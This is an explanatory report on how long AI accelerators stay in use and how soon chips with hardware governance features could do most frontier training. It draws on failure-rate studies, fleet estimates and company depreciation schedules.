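# How long AI chips stay in use, and how soon chips with governance features could do most frontier training

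## What would it mean for governed chips to dominate frontier compute?

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and the largest AI projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Because AI development depends so heavily on these chips, researchers and lawmakers have proposed building governance features into them. These features could prove a chip's location, disable it when its licence expires, or keep a record of its computations that an outsider can verify.

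A governance feature built into a chip's circuitry affects only the chips that have it. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from the research institute Epoch AI. New circuitry can't be added to those chips, so its effect depends on how fast new chips replace old ones, above all in frontier training, the training of the most compute-intensive models of the time.

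### Adding up different chips

AI chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents (H100e), because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The unit is named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

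This comparison uses specifications on paper. Performance on real work also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data, so it can differ greatly from what the specifications suggest. An Epoch analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page in November 2026 found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. H100e therefore probably gives the newest chips too little weight for running models. It is less clear how far this applies to training.

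The compute stock is the total computing power of all accelerators installed and working at a given time. Sales are the computing power that chipmakers add to it in a quarter or a year. Epoch AI's cumulative sales figures overstate the stock slightly because they include retired chips, and more because delivered chips take time to install. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

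### Why some features need new silicon

Many governance mechanisms need no change to the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how ready they are. Those already in operation include cloud providers' billing records, power meters and export controls, which work on chips of any age. Some existing chips could support location checks through software, though a tamper-resistant version would need new hardware. In these checks, a server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay shows the maximum distance between the chip and the server.

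Building governance features into new chips matters most when the chip's owner may be the adversary. An owner can replace software. Firmware, the low-level code that the manufacturer signs, is harder to replace. But *Part II* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how an attacker with physical access to a chip can load altered code by disturbing the chip's voltage as it checks the signature. A component added after manufacture is easier to detach than one inside the chip.

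Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip instead. Each circuit controls an essential operation, such as routing data, and permits it only while an allowance lasts. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with every operation. The key for checking licences is built into the wiring, and an attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. Ten thousand circuits would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's area. But the factory has to build them in when it makes the chip, and Ansari lists such off-switches among the mechanisms that still lack a working prototype.

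Any accelerator without the feature in question is a legacy chip, however new or powerful it is.

### The four lives of an A100

People who argue about how long AI chips last are often measuring different things. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has four lifespans.

The A100's frontier life had ended by the time of Epoch AI's analysis in March 2025. A chip's frontier life runs from its release to the release of the last frontier model trained on it. Epoch counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and considers a chip's frontier life over once seven months pass without another such model. Across five modern chip designs, including the A100, frontier life ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years, with a median of 3.9.

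Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the cost of a chip in its accounts. Suppose a cloud company bought A100 servers at the start of 2021. Spreading the cost over five years brings their book value to zero at the start of 2026, and spreading it over six years brings it to zero a year later, but the chips do the same work either way.

Economic life is harder to define because there are two tests for it. The lenient test is whether a chip earns more than it costs to run. Some A100s evidently still pass, since customers could easily rent them in 2026. The strict test is whether a newer chip would earn more with the same power and space. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, so an operator short of electricity gives up about two thirds of the computation it could get from each megawatt it uses for A100s. Whether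 it should replace them then depends on the price and availability of new chips. Chip designers have also long needed a chip to stay in use for some minimum time, and *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) put the time a machine-learning chip needs to pay off at three years or more.

A chip's physical life ends when it fails permanently. Sean Goedecke reports on his personal blog that Nvidia made A100s until 2024, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. This is a secondhand claim from a company that rents out these servers, and Amazon may have replaced broken GPUs inside them. Still, it is consistent with much of the A100 fleet running after the chip was no longer at the frontier.

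The frontier life of legacy chips affects when they stop training the largest models. Their economic and physical lives affect what else they can do, and for how long. Accounting life is at best indirect evidence on either question.

### Most sales, most of the stock, or most frontier training

"Most chips are governed" can refer to the chips that chipmakers sell, the chips in data centers, or the chips that train frontier models. A hypothetical fleet illustrates how far apart the dates can be when governed chips become the majority in each group.

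Suppose the world owns 100 units of compute, all legacy, when governed chips start to ship in volume (the start date). Sales are 100 units in the first year after that and double every year, and nobody retires any chips. Coverage, the share of newly sold computing power that is governed, is 15% in the first year, 60% in the second and 90% from then on. It rises over the ramp, the period in which a new chip grows from first shipments to most of its maker's output.

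Frontier training uses 10% of the stock each year. The last two columns show two extreme cases, one in which frontier developers get the new chips before anyone else and the other in which they train on chips bought two years earlier.

| Year | Units sold | Governed share of sales | Total stock | Governed share of stock | Governed share of frontier training, developers first in line | Governed share of frontier training, two-year-old chips |
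|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15% | 200 | 8% | 75% | 0% |
| 2 | 200 | 60% | 400 | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 400 | 90% | 800 | 62% | 100% | 15% |
| 4 | 800 | 90% | 1,600 | 76% | 100% | 60% |

Governed chips make up most sales in year 2 and most of the stock in year 3. They do most frontier training in year 1 or year 4, depending entirely on who gets the chips and how long developers keep their training clusters.

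Sales growth, much more than the retirement of old chips, determines when governed chips become the majority of this fleet. To move that date up to year 2, owners would have to scrap about half of all legacy compute, including units only a year or two old. If sales instead stay flat at 50 units a year, governed chips do not reach half the stock until year 6. The lifespan of the old chips then matters a great deal, because scrapping the original 100 units by the end of year 3 would move the date up to year 3.

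Real sales look much more like the doubling case, with the compute sold each quarter growing about 2.5 times a year. New chips also seem to follow the same order, making up most of the compute sold before they make up most of the compute installed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Nvidia's B300 already accounted for most of the computing power the company was selling at the time of publication. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that new Nvidia flagships have taken up to three years to account for most of the installed Nvidia compute.

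Frontier training can differ from both because it uses a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI had perhaps 10% to 15%. Even within such a company, large training runs use a minority of the compute. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. A few purchasing decisions could therefore shift frontier training to governed chips well ahead of the world's stock, or delay that shift.

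### Present, switched on, checked

A chip can have the hardware for a feature without anyone using it. According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large groups of GPUs, supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Attestation is cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and its configuration hasn't been tampered with. The H100, a Hopper chip, is excluded even though it has hardware for attestation. Ansari notes that Nvidia fuses cryptographic keys into the H100 during manufacture, and that the chip's confidential-computing mode can produce attestation reports.

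A Blackwell chip also may not be running the check. Nvidia presented its fleet software as opt-in, and the customer has to install it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. In late November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool then covered more than 100,000 GPUs, by Nvidia's count in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 1% of the roughly ten million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025.

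Somebody also has to review the results of the location checks. Under Nvidia's plan, the US Commerce Department would use them in audits. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, recommends that a certified third party run the location-checking servers and that inspectors follow up leads on site.

From here on, a governed chip is an accelerator whose silicon carries a governance feature that earlier chips lack, with the feature switched on. Excluding chips whose feature is switched off affects the dates, because a legal mandate might turn many of them into governed chips in weeks, without new hardware. The Chip Security Act, still a bill in early December 2026, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The definition does not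 require anyone to check the feature, because regulators can start or stop checks without anyone replacing a chip, but a feature that nobody checks may have very little effect.

### The structure of the estimate

With the terms fixed, the date when governed chips do most frontier training has three parts:

**start date + time for governed compute to outweigh legacy compute ± the lead or lag of frontier training**

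Published estimates add the time needed to develop a feature to the time needed to deploy chips that have it. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add a feature to all leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites an earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for "sufficiently widespread deployment", but doesn't say what share of chips that means. The two estimates are not independent, since Aarne worked on both.

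Governed chips could take over sooner than the first estimate implies, because its displacement figure may be too long. Petrie and Aarne count their 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of the new generation, but the numbers match Epoch's median frontier lives, which run from the old chip's own release to the last frontier model trained on it. A legacy chip released a year before the new generation has already used up a year of its frontier life when the count begins. Newer chips may also have been doing most of the training for a while before that last model.

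Other factors could delay the date. Chipmakers may keep selling legacy chips after the start date, rival designs may never adopt the feature, and a developer who dislikes the feature has a reason to keep old chips in use longer than Epoch's record suggests.

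## How long do accelerators run before they fail?

A developer that wants to avoid governed chips can keep using its legacy chips only while they work. Their lifespan depends on how often they fail and how many of those failures are permanent.

The evidence is reported either as an annualised failure rate, which is the number of failures per chip per year, or as its inverse, the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is the chips' combined running time divided by the number of failures. If 1,000 chips run for a year and 100 fail, the rate is 10% and the MTBF is about ten years per chip. This doesn't show that a typical chip lasts ten years, because the chips were observed for only one year and might all wear out in their fourth.

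### The failure rate in a large training run

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, on 16,384 H100s and reported that the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, attributes 148 of the stoppages to various GPU faults and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, for a total of 220. Epoch AI counts 268 GPU-related failures in the same run.

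Over 54 days, 16,384 GPUs accumulate about 2,424 GPU-years of running time (16,384 × 54 ÷ 365). The two counts then give these rates:

| Count | GPU-related failures | Failures per GPU per year | Years per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov | 220 | 9% | 11 |
| Epoch AI | 268 | 11% | 9 |

Shilov's failure rate is 9% a year, or one failure per eleven GPU-years, while Epoch AI's is 11% a year, or one per nine GPU-years. Epoch AI counts 48 more failures, which are probably smaller categories of GPU fault, since Shilov adds up only the two categories he mentions.

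Shilov also multiplies 9% by three to get 27% over three years. At a constant failure rate, about 24% of chips would fail at least once, because some of the failures would be repeats on the same chip. But he expects failures to become more common after the first year, which would raise that share.

Even at these modest rates, the cluster was large enough to have 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, or about one every five hours.

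### Errors, repairs and dead chips

Those 268 failures may have permanently disabled fewer than 268 chips. GPUs in a large training run constantly exchange results, so a fault in one can stop all the others, even if the faulty GPU works again after a restart.

Errors can far outnumber dead chips, as the logs of Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois, show. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 855 days of these logs, from January 2022 to May 2024. Its main error statistics cover Delta's 848 A40 and A100 GPUs but exclude its 320 H100s, because they were not yet in regular operation. The 848 GPUs logged 63,253 errors. If each error had destroyed a GPU, the average GPU would have lasted less than 12 days.

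A single GPU with faulty memory produced almost all of the 38,905 errors in the largest category. One of these errors persisted for 17 days before anyone dealt with it and produced over a million duplicate log entries, which the researchers merged before counting.

Many of the other errors were disruptive but temporary. The GPUs had 2,136 failures of a small coprocessor that manages the chip, and these nearly always left the GPU unusable until staff reset it or rebooted the server. In one case, recovery took 23 hours because jobs already running on the server had to finish first. The GPUs also had 2,987 errors on NVLink, which connects GPUs in the same server, but about a third of the jobs that encountered one still finished.

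Modern GPUs can also keep working despite some permanent damage. When an A100 finds a memory error it can't correct, such as two bits of a stored value flipping at once, it can replace the faulty row of memory with a spare one. If that fails, it may still be able to isolate the bad section and end only the jobs that use it. Cui and colleagues found that these mechanisms kept the GPU working after about 70% of these double-bit errors. On earlier generations, such an error made the GPU unusable until it was reset.

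Delta's operators replace GPUs that keep producing serious memory faults. Double-bit errors affected six GPUs, failed row replacements affected four, and memory errors that the GPU couldn't isolate affected four. Even if these were 14 different GPUs and the operators scrapped all of them, they would have replaced only about 0.7% of Delta's 848 GPUs per year for these faults. The operators may also have replaced GPUs for other reasons, so the full replacement rate could be higher, but 0.7% is far below the 9% to 11% from Meta's run.

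Delta is also less demanding on GPUs than a frontier training cluster. Its A100s were in use about 51% of the time and its A40s about 40%, and most jobs ran on a single GPU.

The main cost of unreliable chips for the owner of a large cluster may be buying spare capacity to cover failures. Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, which amounts to seven minutes of downtime a day for each server. Cui and colleagues simulated larger systems with the same reliability and found that they would need 5% to 20% more GPUs to absorb the failures. A developer that relies on legacy chips after production ends would have to find those spares among chips that already exist.

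### Early defects and wear-out

Hardware failure rates often follow a "bathtub curve". They start high as defective units break, stay low for some years and then climb as parts wear out. Delta's records show the early part of this pattern. Most of the double-bit errors and failed row replacements occurred while the operators were still testing the system.

Meta's run covered too little of the chips' lives to show how long H100s last. If many of the chips were new, early defects may have inflated the failure rate, and wear-out would not yet have begun. Extrapolating that rate over several years could therefore understate or overstate their durability.

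Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, ran for much longer, from 2012 to 2019. George Ostrouchov and colleagues published its failure records in 2020. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* attributes the unexpected GPU failures that began in 2016 to silver sulfide corroding a resistor on the circuit boards. Failures were more common among GPUs that ran hot or were used more heavily. The resistor is a small component separate from the processor, which may have had years left.

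*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016, including early replacements. Of these, 3,093 failed with double-bit memory errors and 1,127 lost their connection to the server's main processor, so about 22% failed in one of these two ways. Lost connections were most common when the GPUs were around 3.5 years old. Memory failures peaked twice, first at about the same age, which suggests they had more than one cause.

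The 22% figure understates how many GPUs would have failed if all of them had stayed until 2019, because many were removed early while still working. Diamond and Gilbert (2025), in *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment*, describe two mass replacements under warranty in late 2016 and 2017. They find that even in normal operation, the decision to replace a GPU depended partly on whether the operators had recently replaced its neighbours.

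Removals are a poor measure of failures. More than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan's 18,688 positions, so the operators made over 11,000 replacements. Min and colleagues count fewer than half that many failures among the older GPUs, and only a few of the newer GPUs failed.

Survival analysis handles these early departures by comparing the failures at each age with the number of GPUs still under observation at that age. Each cabinet held three stacked cages, and the lowest received the coldest air. Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that over 95% of GPUs in the lowest cage survived three years. At six years, survival there was above 90% in the positions closest to the cold air and over 60% in those farthest from it. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of the same records, confirms that the top cage did worse on both kinds of failure.

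These results are hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic figure from Titan, an MTBF of 2.9 years per GPU, which Epoch AI cites from Ostrouchov and colleagues. Titan's 18,688 GPU positions over six years amount to about 112,000 GPU-years, so that MTBF implies nearly 39,000 failures. Min and colleagues, who include Ostrouchov, count 4,220 failed GPUs in the older batch, or about one for every 27 GPU-years.

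Their count leaves out repeat failures and other kinds of fault, but these would have to outnumber the counted failures by about eight to one to explain the difference. The 2.9 years may be the average age of the GPUs that failed, which would ignore those that survived. In any case, it is not a good estimate of how long a Titan GPU lasted.

### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

A much shorter estimate comes from Shilov, who reported on Tom's Hardware in October 2024 that a data-center GPU in use 60% to 70% of the time typically survives one to two years of AI work, and three at most. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) repeated the claim on October 31.

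Shilov's source was a social media post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor, quoting an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shilov couldn't verify who the architect was, but he thought the claim had merit because modern data-center GPUs draw 700 watts or more, which puts real stress on the silicon.

Goedecke went back to the original quote. The architect was talking about GPUs under constant heavy use for a year or two, and said, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". This is one person's guess at an upper limit, and it doesn't mention the one-year lower end. Goedecke suspects that the quote comes from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour for interviews. Such interviews reward people for sounding confident, and he doubts that someone who knew Google's actual failure rates would have offered a rough guess.

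If GPUs lasted two years on average and failed at a steady rate, Meta's cluster would have lost about 1,200 of them in 54 days of its run. It had 268 GPU-related interruptions, and some of those GPUs presumably recovered. These figures can't rule out a sudden wave of failures in the third year, which would require data from older chips.

That evidence is mostly against the claim. Few of Titan's best-cooled GPUs failed in their first three years. Google has said it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation, although this shows only that some lasted that long. Amazon's claim that it had never retired an A100 server has a similar weakness, but it would be hard to believe if A100s generally died within three years, since the oldest would have been well past that age by 2026. Goedecke also points to Summit, Titan's successor, which ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024.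 He found no sign that its operators had to replace them all.

The architect may still be right about the direction of the effect, since heavier use and more heat were associated with more failures on Titan. Newer GPUs draw more power than Titan's did, and Goedecke accepts that they could be less reliable. None of the three fleets includes Blackwell chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2024, so these failure rates may not apply to the newest accelerators.

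The claim may be appealing partly because people confuse failure with obsolescence. In CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), several experts estimated that chips remain useful for training large language models for 18 months to three years, a range similar to the claim's. They expected the same chips to do lighter work for several more years after that.

### From failure rates to a whole fleet

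Epoch AI's estimate of how much Nvidia compute was installed at the end of 2024 accounts for older chips that had already failed. Epoch assumed that chip lifespans follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The 5-year mean is roughly the geometric midpoint between 3 years, based on the Titan figure, and 9 years, based on Meta's run. The standard deviation comes from estimates by AI Impacts, a research group.

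Epoch AI also tested means of 3 and 9 years with the same standard deviation. The table shows the share of chips that would have failed by a given age under each assumption. It also includes the results from Titan's coolest cage and a case in which chips keep failing at the Llama 3 rate of one per nine GPU-years and every failure is permanent.

| Age | Mean 3 years | Mean 5 years (default) | Mean 9 years | Llama 3 rate, every failure permanent | Titan's coolest cage |
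|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% | under 1% | under 1% | 11% | under 5% |
| 3 years | 50% | 9% | under 1% | 28% | under 5% |
| 6 years | 98% | 75% | 2% | 49% | from under 10% to under 40%, depending on position |

The default looks too pessimistic for older chips, at least where cooling is good. Under it, three quarters of the batch has failed by year six, while even the worst positions in Titan's coolest cage lost less than 40% of their chips. Epoch AI describes both of its inputs as lower bounds on lifespan, because the failures they count were not always fatal. The case for a three-year mean is even weaker if the Titan figure doesn't measure lifespan at all.

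Epoch AI estimates that installed Nvidia compute at the end of 2024 was about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, equal to roughly 4 million H100s, assuming a mean chip lifetime of either 5 or 9 years. Under the pessimistic assumption of a 3-year mean, the estimate falls by roughly a quarter, to about 3 × 10²¹. These figures are heavily rounded, so the difference between the unrounded estimates could be quite a bit smaller or larger. The estimated growth rate is 2.3 times a year in all three cases.

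The total changes so little because the fleet was young. Hopper chips, which first appear in Epoch AI's data in early 2023, made up 77% of installed Nvidia compute in late 2024. Under the default assumption, only about 2% of chips fail within two years.

Lifespan matters more for legacy chips once their production stops, because no new ones replace those that fail. If the last legacy chips enter service on the start date, more than 70% of them would still work three years later under every assumption in the table except the three-year mean, which has the weakest support. After six years, 25% would still work under the default assumption and 98% under the nine-year mean.

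Under the default assumption, most chips last longer than Epoch AI's median frontier life of 3.9 years. Most legacy chips would therefore still work when developers stopped training frontier models on them. The wide range at six years mainly affects how much compute would remain for other uses.

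## What do depreciation schedules say about how long accelerators are kept?

Owners can retire accelerators that still work, so failure rates alone don't show how long legacy chips will stay in use. Depreciation schedules are the most visible evidence of how long owners expect to keep them. Most large buyers assume their servers will be useful for five or six years, longer than the 3.9-year median frontier life.

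### One purchase on three schedules

Most large buyers use straight-line depreciation, which divides the cost of equipment equally over its accounting life. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, uses the example of a company that buys $1 billion of GPU servers:

| Accounting life | Expense per year | Book value after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $333 million | $0 |
| 5 years | $200 million | $400 million |
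| 6 years | $167 million | $500 million |

In all three cases, the company pays $1 billion at the start and eventually reports $1 billion in expenses. For the first three years, a six-year life halves the annual expense compared with a three-year life, so profits look higher. For the next three years, profits look lower because the company is still reporting an expense of $167 million a year, whereas with a three-year life it would report none.

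When a company changes an accounting life, it spreads the remaining book value over the remaining years and does not restate its earlier results. If it cuts the six-year life to five after two years, it has $667 million left to expense over three years instead of four, so the annual expense rises from $167 million to $222 million.

The schedule shouldn't affect when the company replaces the servers, since it has already spent the money. But a longer schedule might make managers reluctant to replace them early. If they scrap the servers after three years, they have to write off $500 million at once on the six-year schedule and nothing on the three-year one.

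### Accounting lives since 2020

The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, repeatedly lengthened the accounting lives of their servers between 2020 and 2024. CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, which specialise in renting out AI chips, have used accounting lives of four to six years.

| Company | Latest accounting life for servers | Changes since 2020, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for a subset | 3 to 4 (2020), 4 to 5 (2022), 5 to 6 (2024), 6 to 5 for a subset (2025) |
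| Microsoft | Two to six years | 4 to 6 (July 2022) |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | 4 to 6 (by 2023) |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most servers to 5.5 (2025) |
| Oracle | Five or six years | — |
| CoreWeave | Six years | 5 to 6 (2023) |
| Lambda | Five years | — |
| Nebius | Five years, in its forecast for 2027 | 4 to 5 (by November 2026) |

A dash marks missing information, not an unchanged schedule. Sean took the current figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and CoreWeave from their latest annual reports. The Lambda figure and Nebius's earlier four-year schedule come from SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), which also reports Amazon's 2020 change. Oracle's entry is less precise because it is the general range that Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* gives for five big technology companies.

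Amazon attributed its 2022 increase in useful lives to improvements in its hardware, software and data-center designs, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, a compilation of the company's filings. Microsoft attributed its increase to advances in technology and to software that helped it run its equipment more efficiently, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*.

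In January 2025, Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, while Meta extended that of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. Amazon attributed its change to the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI and machine learning, in the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* of its 2025 annual report. The change increased Amazon's 2025 depreciation by $1.4 billion and reduced its net income by $1.0 billion. Meta's change reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs. The increase was about 4% of Meta's earnings.

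Amazon's cut probably covered a minority of its equipment. It raised depreciation by $1.4 billion, less than half of the $3.2 billion that the 2024 extension had saved, even though Amazon's cloud business had grown a lot since then. Amazon didn't identify the equipment, but the reason it gave suggests AI servers. *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings* (Usvyatsky, 2025) reported that Amazon had expected the cut to reduce its 2025 operating income by $0.7 billion because of equipment it already owned. The rest of the $1.4 billion presumably came from equipment it bought during the year, so the shorter life may apply to much of what Amazon now buys.

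Few companies changed the useful life they assign to servers in 2026, and those that did mostly lengthened it. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 still gives a range of two to six years for servers and network equipment. Microsoft did extend the life of its data center and office buildings from 15 to 25 years, CFO Dive reported. Fastly, which runs a content-delivery network, lengthened its server life from five years to six. Nebius assumed a five-year life for computing equipment when it forecast that it would break even in late 2027, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026).

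SiliconANGLE predicted in late 2025 that the hyperscalers would converge on five-year depreciation schedules. Nebius has since lengthened its schedule to five years, but Alphabet still generally uses six. Microsoft's range is wide enough that it could already be using a shorter life for GPUs than for other servers.

### The dispute over two or three years

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, thinks these depreciation periods are much too long. He argues that Nvidia releases new chips so quickly that its data-center hardware has an economic life of only two or three years. He estimates that the industry will understate depreciation, and so overstate profits, by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Usvyatsky 2025, *Depreciation of GPUs*).

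Burry's total is plausible if he is right about the lifespan. Depreciating $350 billion of equipment over three years instead of six would add about $58 billion to depreciation each year, or $175 billion over three years, and companies are buying equipment on that scale. But the total isn't evidence for the shorter lifespan, because Burry assumed that lifespan to calculate it.

Customers were still renting A100s in 2026, which weakens Burry's main premise that new chips quickly make old ones uneconomic. New chips do make old ones less competitive, but an economic life of two or three years is hard to defend if a chip only has to cover its running costs. Two or three years is more plausible as the time a chip spends on the most demanding work. SiliconANGLE describes a "value cascade" in which a GPU trains large models for two years, answers users' requests in real time for two more, and runs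 less urgent jobs in years five and six. This is an analysts' framework rather than a measurement, and SiliconANGLE discloses that many of the companies it covers are sponsors or clients.

Nvidia disputed Burry's claims in a memo to Wall Street analysts. Nvidia and CoreWeave have also argued that customers keep older chips booked, which supports longer useful lives. Both have an interest in longer lives, since Nvidia sells the chips and CoreWeave spreads their cost over six years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

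A chip that customers have booked evidently has some use, but its rent may not justify its book value or repay its purchase price with a reasonable return. Rajgopal (2026) makes this distinction in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* and adds that a company replacing its chips quickly doesn't show that the old ones have no value. He separates a chip's purchase price, its earnings inside its owner's business, its resale price, and the cost of buying the same computing capability new. Burry's argument is mostly about the falling cost of new capability, while the replies from Nvidia and CoreWeave are about earnings, so both sides can be right about the same chip.

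Today's bookings may also be weak evidence about the market for old chips in a few years. Hopper chips already made up most of the installed Nvidia compute by late 2024, so the A100s that customers booked in 2026 were a small part of the total. Many more H100s will reach the same age, and by then the shortage that supports demand for old chips may have ended.

### Brightman's three-year estimate

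In 2026, Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, made a more detailed case for short chip lives. By his figures, reported in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a 137% return on investment, but by its fourth year it was losing over $4,400, a return of −34%. He concluded that AI hardware loses its economic value after about three years.

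Under the definition in Tully's article, a chip is obsolete when its revenue no longer covers operating expenses, the cost of capital and the yearly share of its purchase price. This is a sensible test of whether the chip was worth buying. But the purchase price shouldn't affect whether the owner keeps running the chip, because that money has already been spent.

Brightman's numbers suggest that the H100 may show a loss in its fourth year only because he counts depreciation as a cost. Dividing each year's profit or loss by that year's rate of return implies an investment of about $26,000 in the second year and $13,000 in the fourth. If the difference is depreciation, it comes to about $6,700 a year, which is more than the fourth-year loss. The H100 would then have brought in roughly $2,000 more than its other costs that year. Brightman may have calculated the returns differently, and the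 results got worse after year four. But a negative return in his analysis doesn't show that the owner would have switched the chip off.

His second premise is that hyperscalers spend mostly on replacement. According to Tully, he thinks only about a third of their capital spending goes to expansion. That would leave about $430 billion of their $650 billion in 2026 spending for maintaining their position. The industry spent $250 billion in 2024, and some of that went on buildings. Even if the hyperscalers scrapped everything they bought in 2024, replacing it at the original cost would use little more than half of the $430 billion. Most of the $650 billion must therefore be adding capacity. Companies may need that capacity to keep up with competitors, but they can add it without removing many old chips.

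Tully contrasts Brightman's estimate with a statement by Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, that the company's chips, servers and networking gear have useful lives of five to six years. Jassy's statement adds little, since Amazon already uses those lives in its accounts.

Neither side has published records of when large owners switch off their GPUs. There is still a stronger case against a general two-to-three-year life than for it, because old chips remain in use and the arguments for a short life depend heavily on purchase costs. The six-year figure in company accounts is weaker evidence for a six-year life than it appears, because companies adopted it before they owned many GPUs.

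### What a schedule can show

Under US accounting rules, the useful life of equipment is management's estimate of how long it will benefit their company. Usvyatsky cites guidance from the accounting firm PwC that this estimate may differ from the equipment's economic life and physical life. Two companies can reasonably estimate different useful lives for the same chip if one trains models around the clock and the other runs lighter work in cooler conditions.

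An external auditor has to accept a company's estimate of useful life as reasonable, which gives the estimate some weight as evidence. Companies need data to support a change, and Amazon shortened the estimated life of its servers after a formal study. But an auditor doesn't certify that the chips will last exactly that long. If a company later shortens the life because new chips arrived faster than it expected, it is updating its estimate. The original figure was an error only if it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time.

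The estimate also covers servers and network equipment together, without a separate line for GPUs. Usvyatsky points out that when Amazon and Alphabet lengthened their server lives, many of their data centers contained mostly ordinary processors (CPUs). She thinks the better criticism is that companies failed to revisit the estimate as GPUs became a larger share of their equipment. The move from four years to six is therefore good evidence that cloud companies kept ordinary servers longer, but much weaker evidence about how long they keep accelerators.

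A depreciation schedule also doesn't record when equipment leaves service, which can be years after its book value reaches zero. Equipment can also lose value before then without the accounts showing it. Rajgopal explains that a US company has to write equipment down only if the total cash it expects from using and selling the equipment falls below book value, and that the test usually applies to groups of assets. Profitable new servers could therefore prevent a write-down of old ones in the same group that earn very little.

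Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle don't list depreciation separately on their income statements, Mint reports. A new US rule will require companies to show how much depreciation each main category of expenses includes, and it takes effect for most of them in 2028. That will help investors calculate profits, but it won't show how long accelerators stay in use. For that, investors would need the number of chips by model and age, and the number retired each year. Meta doesn't publish such a record, so Rajgopal had to reconstruct its fleet from public data.

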